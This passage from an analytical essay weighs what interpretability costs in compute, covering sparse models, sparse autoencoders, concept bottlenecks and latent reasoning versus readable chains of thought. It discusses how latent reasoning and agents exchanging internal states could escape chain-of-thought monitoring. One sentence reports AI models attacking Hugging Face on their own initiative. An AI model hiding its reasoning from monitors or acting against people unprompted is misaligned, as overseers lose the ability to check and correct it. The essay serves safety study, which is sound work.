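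The circuits can also be misleading. A replication for Anthropic's fellowship programme, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. It then applied the freezing method to a nonsense task, in which the model had to write "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The method found a circuit of about 30 parts that was right more than 95% of the time, although the model had never learned this rule. Some parts also did different jobs in the full model and in the extracted circuit. The problem comes from the extraction method rather than sparse training, so a better method may fix it. Until then, developers who accept the penalty for a more readable model can't be sure they are reading it correctly.

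### Why sparsity is expensive

Much of the penalty comes from using chips built for dense blocks of numbers. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on such blocks, but only about 60 trillion in the units that can handle scattered numbers. A program that skips the zeros therefore loses about 94% of the chip's speed before it saves any work. Gao and colleagues found that skipping the zeros is still faster when fewer than 1% of the weights are nonzero, but their training method couldn't take advantage of this. To decide which weights to keep, the training program has to calculate an update and store running averages for every weight, including those at zero. Many neurons also stop working during training, which wastes the compute used on them.

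Some of this extra computing time is avoidable, because the replication's training code ran about three times faster than the original. If that speed-up held for large models, a 100-fold penalty in chip-hours would fall to about 33-fold.

It is less clear how the penalty changes with scale. When Gao and colleagues made a model wider but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, it became both more capable and more readable. But wider models also cost more to train, so this doesn't show that k falls. They give a single range for the penalty and don't show how it varies with model size. They also struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, far fewer than commercial models have. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still lists this limit as a challenge and notes that sparse training needs substantially more compute. A year of further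 work has made the method easier to study, but it is still too expensive to use in products.

### Limiting neurons instead of weights

A milder constraint limits how many neurons can be active at once, without restricting the weights. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained small models on children's stories. In their main readable model, only the eight most active of each layer's 8,192 neurons can pass on a signal, so each neuron has to specialise. One responds to planning verbs, another to the moral at the end of a story and another to loud sounds.

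The researchers measured readability by asking a language model to describe a neuron and then to predict, from the description alone, which texts would activate it. Its predictions were right 87% of the time for the sparse model and 61% for a dense model with the same loss, compared with 50% for guessing. For 14 of 15 further prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons was enough to reproduce the model's prediction.

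The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons per layer to match the dense model's loss. If layers pass each other a list of d numbers, the attention part of a layer has about 4d² weights. The neurons have about 8d² weights in the dense model and 64d² in the sparse one, so a layer grows from 12d² to 68d², a factor of 5.7. Because only eight neurons are active, good software could skip nearly all of the work on the neurons' output weights, which make up half of the neurons' share. That would leave about 36d², a factor of 3. This puts k at roughly 3 to 6, far below 100, but the model is less readable than a weight-sparse one because its attention is still dense.

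The penalty also rises slowly as the constraint tightens. According to the researchers' formula, going from 64 active neurons to 8 requires only about 2.3 times as many neurons for the same loss. But these results all come from five-layer models with the vocabulary of a small child, and nobody knows whether the ratio holds for models that write software.

Attention, which moves information between words, may be even less expensive to simplify. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) took finished models with up to 7 billion parameters and trained them further to use fewer attention connections without letting the loss rise above its original level. The models ended up with about 0.4% of their connections and no increase in pretraining loss, so the developer's only definite expense is the extra training. This suggests that ordinary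 models contain many connections they don't need, and that some of what makes them hard to read serves no purpose.

### Sparse autoencoders as a substitute

Other researchers leave the model unchanged and translate its internal numbers, or activations, into a more readable form. They usually use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network whose encoder turns each list of activations into a much longer list and keeps only the few largest entries. A decoder then rebuilds an approximation of the original list from those entries. Because each entry is rarely active, many entries come to represent something recognisable, such as the past tense or the names of characters.

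Researchers can measure what the translation loses by putting the rebuilt activations back into the model and running the rest of the model on them. When OpenAI did this with GPT-4 in 2024, using an autoencoder with 16 million entries, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute. For a model that had to run on the translation, k would therefore be about 10. The test replaced the activations at only one point in the model, and replacing them at every layer would probably lose more.

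But the model doesn't have to run on the autoencoder's reconstruction. It can use its own activations while the autoencoder runs beside it, so performance stays the same and the operator's only added expense is running the autoencoder. However, people who read the autoencoder's output can't see what it fails to reconstruct, and the GPT-4 result suggests that this missing part matters.

A newer experiment found that such translations can be far from a model's real workings. Korznikov and colleagues applied an autoencoder to their own sparse model, whose true units they already knew, and gave it the correct number of total units and of active ones. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the units it found scored 0.465 on average. A transcoder, a similar tool that imitates what a layer does to its input, scored 0.709, and its error in reproducing the layer's output was 3.8 times smaller. These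 figures can't be converted into compute, but they suggest the tools have improved and are still unreliable even under favourable conditions.

The translation may not always be necessary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, found that a language model's ordinary neurons describe its circuits as sparsely as an autoencoder does. Someone tracing a circuit could then work with the original model, with a k of 1.

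### Concept bottlenecks and Steerling-8B

A model with a concept bottleneck must describe its input in named concepts before it answers. A program that identifies birds might first decide whether the wings are black and the beak is long, then name the species from those answers alone. People can check and correct the intermediate answers.

No fixed list of concepts covers everything people write about, so a language model needs a more flexible design. The company Guide Labs released a model of this kind with 8 billion parameters in February 2026. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) describes how the model splits its final internal state into three parts: about 33,000 concepts that the developers labelled, about 100,000 that the model discovered itself, and a remainder. The score for each possible word is the sum of what these parts contribute. For example, the word "court" might have a score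 of 6, with 3 from a labelled concept for legal proceedings, 2 from discovered concepts and 1 from the remainder. A user can see that half the score comes from the legal concept, and can turn that concept down to make the word less likely.

The labels take a lot of work to produce before training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that extracted hundreds of millions of descriptive tags from documents, merged them into the list of concepts and then labelled more than a trillion tokens of text. A developer can reuse the labels for later models, so most of this work is done only once.

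The concept module makes up a smaller share of larger models, because the list of concepts stays the same length while the rest of the model grows. It accounts for about 89% of the parameters in a model with 10 million, but only 4% in Steerling-8B. Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the module, over a thousandfold range of compute, and found that it made them worse at predicting text by the same small amount at every scale. If this holds, k stays near 1 for very large models, whereas the argument from competition depends on the opposite.

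The evidence at 8 billion parameters is weaker because it compares Steerling-8B with other developers' models, not with an otherwise identical ordinary model. Extrapolating from the small models with concepts gave a predicted loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, but its actual loss was 2.72. At the rates loss fell with compute in the small models, closing that gap would take about twice the compute. With an error that large, we can't use the forecast to determine whether k is 1.1 or 2.

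The table compares Steerling-8B with other open models. The scores come from Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), the company's online summary of the same work. The last column leaves out GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Training compute relative to Steerling-8B | Average of 7 benchmarks | Average without GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 | 52.9 |
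| LLaMA2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 | 54.6 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 | 60.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4 | 62.8 |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 | 61.9 |

Guide Labs emphasises that Steerling-8B beats two models that used twice its compute and comes within about 10% of the group's average. It beats those two models only because of its score on GSM8K, a maths benchmark. Without GSM8K, Steerling-8B ranks last, and its good score there may be partly due to a late stage of training with extra mathematics and code. LLaDA is probably the most informative comparison because it is also a diffusion model, which fills in hidden words in a passage instead of always writing the next one. LLaDA used twice as much compute as Steerling-8B and scores ten points higher.

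The age of the rival models also matters, because k compares a constrained system with the best unconstrained one, and LLaMA2 dates from July 2023. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, the best developers could match LLaMA2 by February 2026 with about a hundredth of its compute. Steerling-8B used about half of LLaMA2's compute, so k could be as high as 50. Most of that gap would probably come from Guide Labs' data and other methods, not from the concepts. A better-equipped developer might lose very little by adding the same module to a leading model, but nobody has published such a test.

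Steerling-8B is also only partly readable. The module sits between the last layer and the choice of word, so people can see which concepts led to a word but not how the layers below arrived at those concepts. Guide Labs reports that over 84% of the contribution to each token comes through the concept module, but this figure includes the discovered concepts, which have no human label. In a post on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Steerling-8B*, a critic argues that training a model to match labels could make it look interpretable even if the labelled concepts don't cause its decisions. The model's design partly addresses this concern, since the contributions add up to the score and removing the remainder had little effect on several benchmarks, but it doesn't ensure that a label describes everything its concept does.

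### Running a readable model or studying an unreadable one

A developer who builds a readable model pays the inference penalty for every answer. A developer who studies an ordinary model pays once for the study, however many people use the model afterwards. Let c be the yearly cost of running the ordinary model, t the number of years in service and S the cost of studying it. If we leave training aside, studying is cheaper when

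S < (k − 1) × c × t

Suppose a model costs $100 million a year to run and its developer replaces it after one year. If k is 1.04, the readable design saves money only if the study would cost more than $4 million. If k is 5, the threshold is $400 million, and if k is 100, it is $9.9 billion. Almost any research programme would therefore cost less than the extra expense of running a weight-sparse model, while the extra expense of a concept bottleneck might be about the same as the cost of a study. Heavy use favours study because it makes c larger, and frequent replacement favours readable designs because each new model needs a new study.

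An interpretable model shows how it reaches its answers more reliably than an explanation of an opaque model does. Rudin points out that such an explanation can never be completely faithful, since a perfect one would make the original model unnecessary. If the explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the user can't tell which. An explanation may also reproduce the model's answers from different facts. Journalists at ProPublica built a simple approximation of COMPAS that used race and concluded that COMPAS used it too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may rely only on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

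Gao and colleagues suggest combining the options by building a readable model as a research instrument. In one experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, using small networks called bridges to translate between the two models' activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. They propose training such a sparse model only on important behaviour such as deception, because covering everything a leading model does would cost too much.

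People can also use a readable model to learn about opaque models that have no such connection to it. Dense models of similar capability, for instance, turned out to share the bracket-counting circuit's failure on long lists. In a later account of the work, Gao and colleagues said they aimed to fully interpret a model about as capable as GPT-3, from 2020. A developer could afford a hundredfold or greater penalty for one research model of that size, even without ever selling it. Weight-sparse models would then remain in use for research even if competition removed them from the market.

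### Does readability pay for itself?

Supporters of readable models reply that the penalty doesn't account for the benefits of readability. In the New York project, the team found faults in the data because it could see what its models were doing. Simple models also leave less room for mistakes in use. If a clerk makes an error in 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one error, compared with 3% of forms with three entries. Rudin says that such errors have sometimes decided whether a person got bail.

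If compute makes up 10% of total costs, doubling compute costs (k = 2) adds 10% to the total. Better debugging could plausibly be worth that much to a hospital or a power company. Multiplying compute costs by 100 (k = 100) would add almost ten times the original total, which only customers willing to pay far more could cover.

Most of the evidence on savings from readable language models comes from Guide Labs, a company that sells them. Its *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) describes how an operator can trace a harmful answer to the concepts behind it and suppress them while the model runs, instead of retraining it. This could save time and money. But developers can also adjust the internals of ordinary models, as the experiment with bridges shows, so a readable model's advantage is only what it saves compared with doing that. Nobody has yet measured that difference in money.

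The value of being able to trust a model is harder to estimate. According to *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), Google replaced the official air quality index with an outside company's secret model during the 2018 California wildfires. Rudin says that pollution models of this kind have described highly polluted air as safe to breathe. A readable model might have let people spot the fault, and a company that expects to be blamed for such mistakes has a reason to pay for one. But even with a secret model, people could have found the fault by comparing its results with the official index.

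Courts went on using COMPAS even though the three rules are as accurate, cheaper to run and easier to check. This suggests that savings and trust may not be enough to get a readable model adopted. Rudin blames the market. A company can charge for each prediction from a secret formula, but nobody has an obvious way to make money from three rules that anyone can copy. Defendants would gain most from a readable model, but they don't choose which model the court buys. Unless the law requires explanations, an opaque model can win such a market without being more efficient.

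## What it costs to make a model reason in readable text

Today's commercial reasoning models already have one part that people can read, the chain of thought. It is mostly in ordinary language, so a person or another AI program can check it for mistakes or signs of misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, calls this a valuable but fragile opportunity for safety. Developers use chains of thought mainly because they improve answers to hard problems, so developers give up little by keeping them as long as nothing works better. Keeping them would become a competitive disadvantage if latent reasoning, in which a model works through the steps in its internal numbers instead of in text, gave equally good answers for less compute.

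Models write out their reasoning because each token gets only one pass through a fixed stack of layers. Within a pass, information moves up through the layers and across from earlier tokens to later ones, but never from a late layer back to an early one. Suppose a problem takes 500 steps, each depending on the one before, and one pass can fit 50. The model can do 50 steps, write an intermediate result as a token, and read that token at the first layer on its next pass, so it can finish in ten passes. Korbak and colleagues conclude that any long enough chain of dependent steps in a transformer has to go through the text.

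Models learn from human writing and mostly use words as people do, though a model could still give words private meanings that make its text unintelligible. Korbak and colleagues also distinguish problems that a model has to reason through in writing from those where it only tends to. A developer can train away the tendency, for instance by penalising long answers, but removing text that the model needs makes it worse at the task.

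### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, give a way to calculate an upper limit on how much a model can work out between one readable token and the next. They break the model's work into simple operations on at most two numbers, such as one addition, and count how many must happen one after another (the depth). Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but has a depth of only three, because four pairs can be added at once, then two pairs of sums, then the last pair.

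The depth of a network is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function. The definition excludes enormous circuits because they could store every answer in a table. Opaque serial depth is the largest such depth between readable points. In an ordinary language model, those points are the tokens. Finding the shallowest circuit is impractical for a large network, so the figures for Google's Gemma 3 models are upper bounds, calculated for the longest text each model accepts.

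| Model | Parameters | Opaque serial depth, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 1 billion | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 billion | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12 billion | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 11,662 |

The largest model has 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Text length also has little effect, since doubling it adds only 20 to the largest model's depth. Ordinary growth in model size therefore increases the room for hidden reasoning only slowly.

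Changing the design can have a much larger effect. If Gemma 3 27B passed 1,000 internal states to itself instead of 1,000 readable tokens, its bound would rise about a thousandfold, to nearly 12 million. A model that stored unreadable states in a permanent memory and kept reworking them would have no fixed bound.

Some efficient designs have less hidden depth, however. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token uses only a few of the many sub-networks in a layer, which saves compute. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ran an automatic calculator on a model of this kind that uses about 11 billion parameters per token. It gave a depth of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B by the same method. A developer who adopts such a design to save money may therefore also limit how much the model can work out unseen. (The measure shows only how much room there is for hidden reasoning, and a model may leave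 most of it unused.)

### How much a token can carry

The case for latent reasoning starts from how little information a token carries. The mixture-of-experts model has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, so choosing one conveys at most log₂ 151,936, or about 17 bits. The model computes that choice from a list of 2,048 numbers, which at 16 bits each take up 32,768 bits, about 1,900 times as much. Picking a token reduces that list to one word or fragment, and the next pass through the layers starts from that token.

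The ratio exaggerates the loss, because the model keeps much of its earlier work. It caches internal results for each token, and attention can look them up when the model processes later tokens. A commenter called nostalgebraist, replying to Arike's (2025) review of several latent designs, *On Recent Results in LLM Latent Reasoning*, argued that comparing a token with an internal state is unfair for this reason. Only the route back to the first layer is as narrow as a token. The cache also grows with every token, whereas some latent designs have to fit all their intermediate results into a state of fixed size. Such a design might do badly on a task that requires collecting hundreds of results and then comparing them.

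We therefore can't infer from the 1,900-fold ratio that text wastes compute, and have to look at how latent systems perform.

### Continuous thoughts

Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", removes the token from the loop. An ordinary model picks a token and feeds it back in at the first layer. Coconut skips the choice and feeds back the last layer's list of numbers. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, trained it in stages:

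1. The model learns to solve problems with written steps.
2. The researchers replace the first written step with one or more continuous thoughts and train the model to predict the rest of the text.
3. They replace the second step, then the third, until the model writes only the answer.

A continuous thought doesn't have to settle on one word, so it could in principle keep several possible next steps open. This should help with ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles in which the model has to find a path through a web of statements and can easily take a wrong turn. Hao and colleagues found that GPT-2, a small model from 2019, solved 97.0% of these puzzles with continuous thoughts and 77.5% with text. Continuous thoughts also reduced the average number of tokens from 49.4 to 14.2. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, they reduced the number of tokens from 25.0 to 8.2, but accuracy fell from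 42.9% to 34.1%. Accuracy without either kind of reasoning was 16.5%.

The success on puzzles may have little to do with the continuous thoughts. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) trained GPT-2 and three newer small models in the same way on ProsQA, then removed the continuous thoughts. The models' predictions changed by at most 1.0%. If the models had been using the thoughts to search, removing them should have made the answers much worse. More likely, the staged training taught the models to solve these puzzles within an ordinary pass through the layers.

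### Looped transformers

A looped transformer sends the same text through the same layers several times before it writes the next token, which adds steps without adding weights. Saunshi and others proved in 2025 that a looped model can finish in fewer passes than a chain of thought on some problems that can be split into parts and worked on simultaneously.

Huginn, one of the larger early looped models, has a few layers that process the text, a middle block that repeats, and a few layers that produce the next token. It can stop looping when another round would barely change its prediction, so easy tokens get less compute than hard ones. Arike reports that on GSM8K it clearly beat a version of itself without loops. In mathematics and coding, it also beat some older open models with 7 billion parameters, but lost to a newer one, OLMo 2. Huginn still writes ordinary text between loops, so a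 developer could use loops and a chain of thought together.

Other designs use latent reasoning to replace the text. Fan, Svete and Lee (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, found that earlier methods of this kind match written reasoning in very small models but fall behind from about 1 billion parameters, and that the gap grows with size. Their own system, LOTUS, works as follows:

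1. After the question, it inserts 150 blank positions, in six blocks of 25, with one block for each expected step of the solution.
2. The model processes all the blanks at once and adds the resulting internal states back to them.
3. It repeats this for six loops.
4. It writes the answer, using the final states in place of written working.

During training, each final state also has to predict the matching token of a written solution. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems each method solved.

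| Model | No reasoning | Written reasoning | Earlier latent method | LOTUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 19.1 | 42.7 | 42.6 | 44.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 28.8 | 58.4 | 56.1 | 57.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 38.3 | 71.5 | 62.3 | 70.0 |

At 3 billion parameters, LOTUS nearly matches the accuracy of written reasoning. Its reasoning takes 133 milliseconds per problem, compared with 339 for written reasoning. When the written solutions use full sentences instead of bare equations, LOTUS takes 141 milliseconds and written reasoning takes 964, with almost the same accuracy (68.1% for LOTUS and 68.4% for written reasoning).

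LOTUS is faster than written reasoning but uses more compute. It sends 150 positions through the model six times, which makes 900 passes of a single position. A solution written in bare equations has about 25 tokens, judging by the counts of Hao and colleagues, and needs one pass for each, so LOTUS does roughly 36 times as many operations. It finishes sooner because it does them in parallel, and because Fan and colleagues timed one problem at a time, when much of the chip would otherwise have been idle. A busy service can fill that idle capacity with other customers' questions. Measured in operations, written reasoning has a k well below 1 here, though the user waits longer for an answer.

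Much of that time goes to generating unnecessary words. The same Llama model was nearly three times as fast with bare equations as with full sentences, and more accurate (71.5% against 68.4%). People can read equations, so a developer could recover much of the lost speed while keeping the reasoning readable.

LOTUS also depends on written reasoning during training. When it wasn't trained to match a written solution, its accuracy at 3 billion parameters fell from 70.0% to 63.3%. Training it to match one also keeps its internal states partly readable. When Fan and colleagues converted each state into its most likely token, 70.9% of the tokens matched the standard solution. Nobody has shown that the method works outside school mathematics, and it can't handle harder problems simply by running more loops. A model trained with six loops did slightly worse with seven, and solutions with more than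 six steps have to continue in text.

Written reasoning isn't always the most accurate method, though. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compared written and latent reasoning in a model with 1 billion parameters. Written reasoning scored 61.9% in mathematics, against about 56% for two latent methods. On common-sense questions it scored 62.9%, the latent methods scored 64.4% and 66.4%, and a model that answered without reasoning scored highest, at 68.3%. On questions like these, competition would favour dropping both written and latent reasoning.

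Ferreira and colleagues also tested how well an observer could tell when a model had relied on a hint in the question. Small detectors trained on the model's internal numbers worked about equally well for written and latent reasoning. An operator who switched to latent reasoning could therefore still watch for a known problem, if they had access to the model's internals and labelled examples to train a detector. People who have only the model's output could no longer see its reasoning.

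### Agents that exchange internal states

Companies increasingly use several AI agents on one job. The agents usually send each other text, but they could exchange internal states instead, an idea that Hao and colleagues trace to 2023 work by Pham and others. The sending agent does its part of the job and passes on lists of numbers from its layers. The receiving agent inserts these in place of a message's words.

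In the mixture-of-experts model described above, a 100-token message holds at most about 215 bytes, while 100 internal states take up about 410,000 bytes. Those states might convey doubts and alternatives that the sender would leave out of a written summary.

How much time agents could save by skipping text depends on why the sender writes. In the tests by Fan and colleagues, the 3-billion-parameter model took about 16 milliseconds to read a question but 339 to write its reasoning, because it reads tokens in parallel and writes them one by one. If an agent has already reached its conclusion and writes only to pass it to another agent, skipping the text could save up to about 95% of the time for that exchange. But an agent that has to write to reach its conclusion saves nothing, unless it can also reason without text.

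An internal state is useful only to a model that can interpret it. Copies of one model share an internal format, but models from different companies would need a trained translator, which a new version of either model could make obsolete. Text works between any two models, and between models and people. A company that buys agents from several suppliers therefore has a commercial reason to keep using text, even if nobody reads the messages.

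### Parallel training and larger models

Latent reasoning also makes training slower. When a model learns from written solutions, every token is known in advance, so the chips can process a whole passage at once. Each continuous thought depends on the one before it, so the model has to compute them in order. Hao and colleagues needed n + 1 sequential passes to train on a problem with n thoughts, and they name training efficiency as an unsolved problem. Huginn's developers saved compute by calculating corrections through only the last eight loops. Arike suspects that this shortcut keeps the model from learning long plans in its internal states.

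This objection is weaker for reinforcement learning, where a model has to generate its own chains of thought token by token anyway before anyone can reward its answers. Text loses some of its advantage as developers spend more on this stage.

Nostalgebraist's comment raises the more general objection that a developer could use the compute spent on loops to run a larger ordinary model instead. A pass through N weights takes about 2N operations per token, so R loops take about 2NR, the same as one pass through a model with R × N weights. Four loops through a block of 2 billion weights take as much compute as one pass through 8 billion. The looped model needs less memory, but if the 8-billion-weight model gives better answers, the loops waste compute. Huginn did better than its twin without loops, but this doesn't settle the question because the twin used less compute per token. Settling it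 would require comparing a looped model with the best ordinary model that uses the same total compute, including whatever chain of thought helps each one most.

Latent designs have not yet won that comparison at the scale of commercial models, so for now the evidence suggests that requiring readable reasoning puts a developer at little or no disadvantage on hard problems. The disadvantage could still become large if someone found a better design.

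### Smaller models that reason for longer

A developer can also make an ordinary model's reasoning easier to follow by having it do more of the work in text and less in its layers. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tested this with a family of models whose pretraining compute varied a hundredfold. The models were then trained with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding problems. The researchers ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort and measured how well a second AI model, the monitor, could infer relevant facts about the first model's behaviour from what the first model wrote.

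Models that wrote longer reasoning were generally easier to monitor. A small model that reasoned at length was easier to monitor than an equally capable large model that reasoned briefly, but it used more inference compute. If the large model used that extra compute to reason longer, it would do slightly better than the small one. OpenAI calls what a developer gives up by choosing the small model a "monitorability tax".

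A made-up example shows how to turn this into k. Suppose the large model has ten times as many weights as the small one and answers a question with 1,000 tokens, while the small model needs 15,000 tokens to do as well. The small model's inference penalty is then

k = 15,000 ÷ (10 × 1,000) = 1.5

The small model also needs much less pretraining, so k for pretraining is below 1. A developer with few customers might save money overall by choosing it, but one with many would pay more. Customers might also have to wait longer for 15,000 tokens, although a small model produces each one faster. OpenAI didn't account for waiting time.

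The experiment has some weaknesses. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one was out of line with the others, perhaps by chance. The capability tests also resembled the training problems, so they may understate how far a small model falls behind on unfamiliar work. On the most demanding tasks, perhaps no smaller model can match the best one however long it reasons, in which case k would have no finite value.

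Operators can avoid some of the extra compute by asking for more text only when they need it. In the same study, asking the model follow-up questions, such as whether it had used a hint, made it easier to monitor, especially when it had reasoned only briefly at first. If an operator asks follow-up questions on 2% of answers, and this doubles the compute for each of those answers, total compute rises by 2%.

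### What models can do without writing

The need to write out reasoning protects its readability only on tasks that are too hard to do without writing, and the range of such tasks is shrinking. Ward, Gould and Woodruff measured how well models do without written reasoning in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a study from Redwood Research and other groups. They gave 14 models questions from 43 benchmarks and made them answer immediately. They estimated how long each question takes a person with a calculator, pen and paper, and found the question length at which each model gets half the answers right.

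For GPT-5.5, released in 2026, that length is about three minutes. It has doubled roughly every 373 days since 2019, with a 95% interval from 167 to 691 days. If the trend continues, it will reach about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. Another AI model estimated some of the human times, and some questions test memory more than reasoning. Even so, the figures are more likely to be too low than too high, because Ward and colleagues forced the models to answer in an unfamiliar way.

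The researchers also measured difficulty by the fewest tokens that o3-mini, an older reasoning model, needed to solve each question. GPT-5.5 can answer questions that took o3-mini about 1,500 tokens without writing out its reasoning. If a model can answer such a question equally well without writing, an operator who still requires written reasoning pays for hundreds of tokens only so that someone can read them. The extra cost of readable reasoning could therefore be high on short tasks and close to zero on long ones.

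So far, the length of tasks that models can complete has grown faster with written reasoning than without it. Ward and colleagues cite an earlier finding that, with written reasoning, the length of software tasks models can complete doubles every 182 days. At that rate, it grows about fourfold in 373 days, compared with twofold without written reasoning. The two trends come from different sets of tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a developer who gave up written reasoning would fall further behind each year. Even so, the number of tasks that models can complete without written reasoning would keep growing.

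### Training for informative reasoning

Training a model to write less is a simpler way to save compute than latent reasoning. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, did this with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, by penalising long answers to questions that it always got right. Its median reasoning on hard science questions shrank from 681 tokens to 230. The shorter text left out more of the steps that a reader would need, and the model's accuracy fell from 50.4% to 44.3% on those questions and from 77.9% to 58.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition. A rival who cut the text in this way would save about two-thirds of the reasoning tokens but sell a less accurate model.

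The researchers then trained the model to make its reasoning more informative. For each question, the model writes several chains of thought, each with its own answer. The training program rewards a chain when its answer is much more likely after that chain than after the others, so a chain that would fit any answer gets no reward. The program concentrates on the least informative chains and limits how far the model can change the answer that follows from a given chain.

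After this training, the shortened model regained 56% of the readability it had lost, as rated by another AI model, and kept 80% of its token savings. The median length of its reasoning grew from 230 to 311 tokens. Accuracy also rose, from 44.3% to 46.6% on the science questions and from 58.8% to 64.2% on AIME, which partly offset the increase in length.

Anwar and colleagues also applied the method to the original model, at two settings.

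| | Original | Stricter limit on changes | Looser limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond), % correct | 50.4 | 50.8 | 49.6 |
| General knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro), % correct | 78.6 | 78.6 | 79.0 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME), % correct | 77.9 | 78.3 | 80.8 |
| Average sentences of reasoning on science questions | 71 | 81 | 115 |

Accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly. The model wrote 14% more with the stricter limit and 62% more with the looser one, which puts k for reasoning tokens on these questions at about 1.1 to 1.6. A smaller model trained with the same method on safety questions wrote slightly less than before, so the added length isn't inevitable. But without the limit on changes, the shortened GPT-OSS-120B wrote almost four times as much as with it, and its score on the science questions dropped to 27.4%.

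Some readability may come with no extra training. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that reinforcement learning for correct answers can make reasoning easier to monitor, and OpenAI saw monitorability increase early in its own training runs. But allowing longer texts during training sometimes reduced this benefit while improving performance. A developer who chose training settings by test scores alone could therefore end up with a less readable model without intending to.

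## GPT-6 Astra as a test of whether competition erodes readable reasoning

In April 2025, Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. In the scenario, a fictional leading company switches to latent reasoning in March 2027 because its models can pass far more information from step to step as internal numbers than as text. OpenAI seemed to move in that direction about six months before that date. On 1 September 2026, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had built its next model, GPT-6 Astra, with recurrent depth, a looped design like Huginn's. OpenAI released Astra two days later.

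Loops are commercially attractive because they get more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model (Hashim, 2026, *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future…*, reports that many businesses were complaining about the price of leading models, and cites studies in which looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. At those rates, a developer that refused to use loops would face a k of 2 to 10. The figure for Astra is probably lower, because OpenAI limited its use of loops and some of the saving is in memory rather than computing power.

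Kahn also mentions protection against copying, since rivals can train a model on another model's written reasoning but not on reasoning that never becomes text. But OpenAI gains little from this because it has hidden its models' raw chains of thought from customers since its first reasoning model, o1-preview. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) says that preventing copying was a secondary reason for hiding them, and that the main reason was to avoid any pressure to train the reasoning to look good, which could teach a model to leave out whatever looks bad.

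### The dispute over the loops

The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, thought the company had apparently crossed one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, pointed out that after several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own initiative in July 2026, investigators worked out what had happened partly by reading the models' chains of thought.

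Pachocki immediately replied that Astra's depth of computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. He didn't deny that Astra used loops, but he and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited them to keep the reasoning legible. If a problem takes GPT-4 ten passes, a model with twice the depth needs five, so it still has to write out intermediate results, but half as many.

On this view, a modest loop is much like adding a few layers. A model that runs through 32 layers twice does as much computation in sequence as an ordinary model with 64 layers, and developers have long made their models deeper without causing such alarm. The models in *AI 2027*, by contrast, carry their internal states forward from one step to the next, so their hidden reasoning can continue for much longer.

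Loops are easier to add than layers. A deeper ordinary model requires a new and more expensive training run, whereas Huginn, which averaged 32 loops in training, could run with 64 afterwards. A developer under competitive pressure might be able to add loops in the same way. However, Huginn has only 3.5 billion parameters, and Loopie, a 20-billion-parameter looped model from July 2026, uses two loops. Extra loops may therefore stop being worth the compute long before the reasoning becomes unreadable.

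According to Kahn, several experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. Kokotajlo told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and urged him to lead work on an industry-wide standard with precise technical specifications. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Pachocki has himself warned against a race into unmonitorability. Such a race could start if rivals wrongly believed that OpenAI had abandoned readable reasoning, since they would then have a reason to abandon it too. Publishing even one figure about Astra's depth may therefore have reduced the pressure on them.

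### How much readability Astra lost

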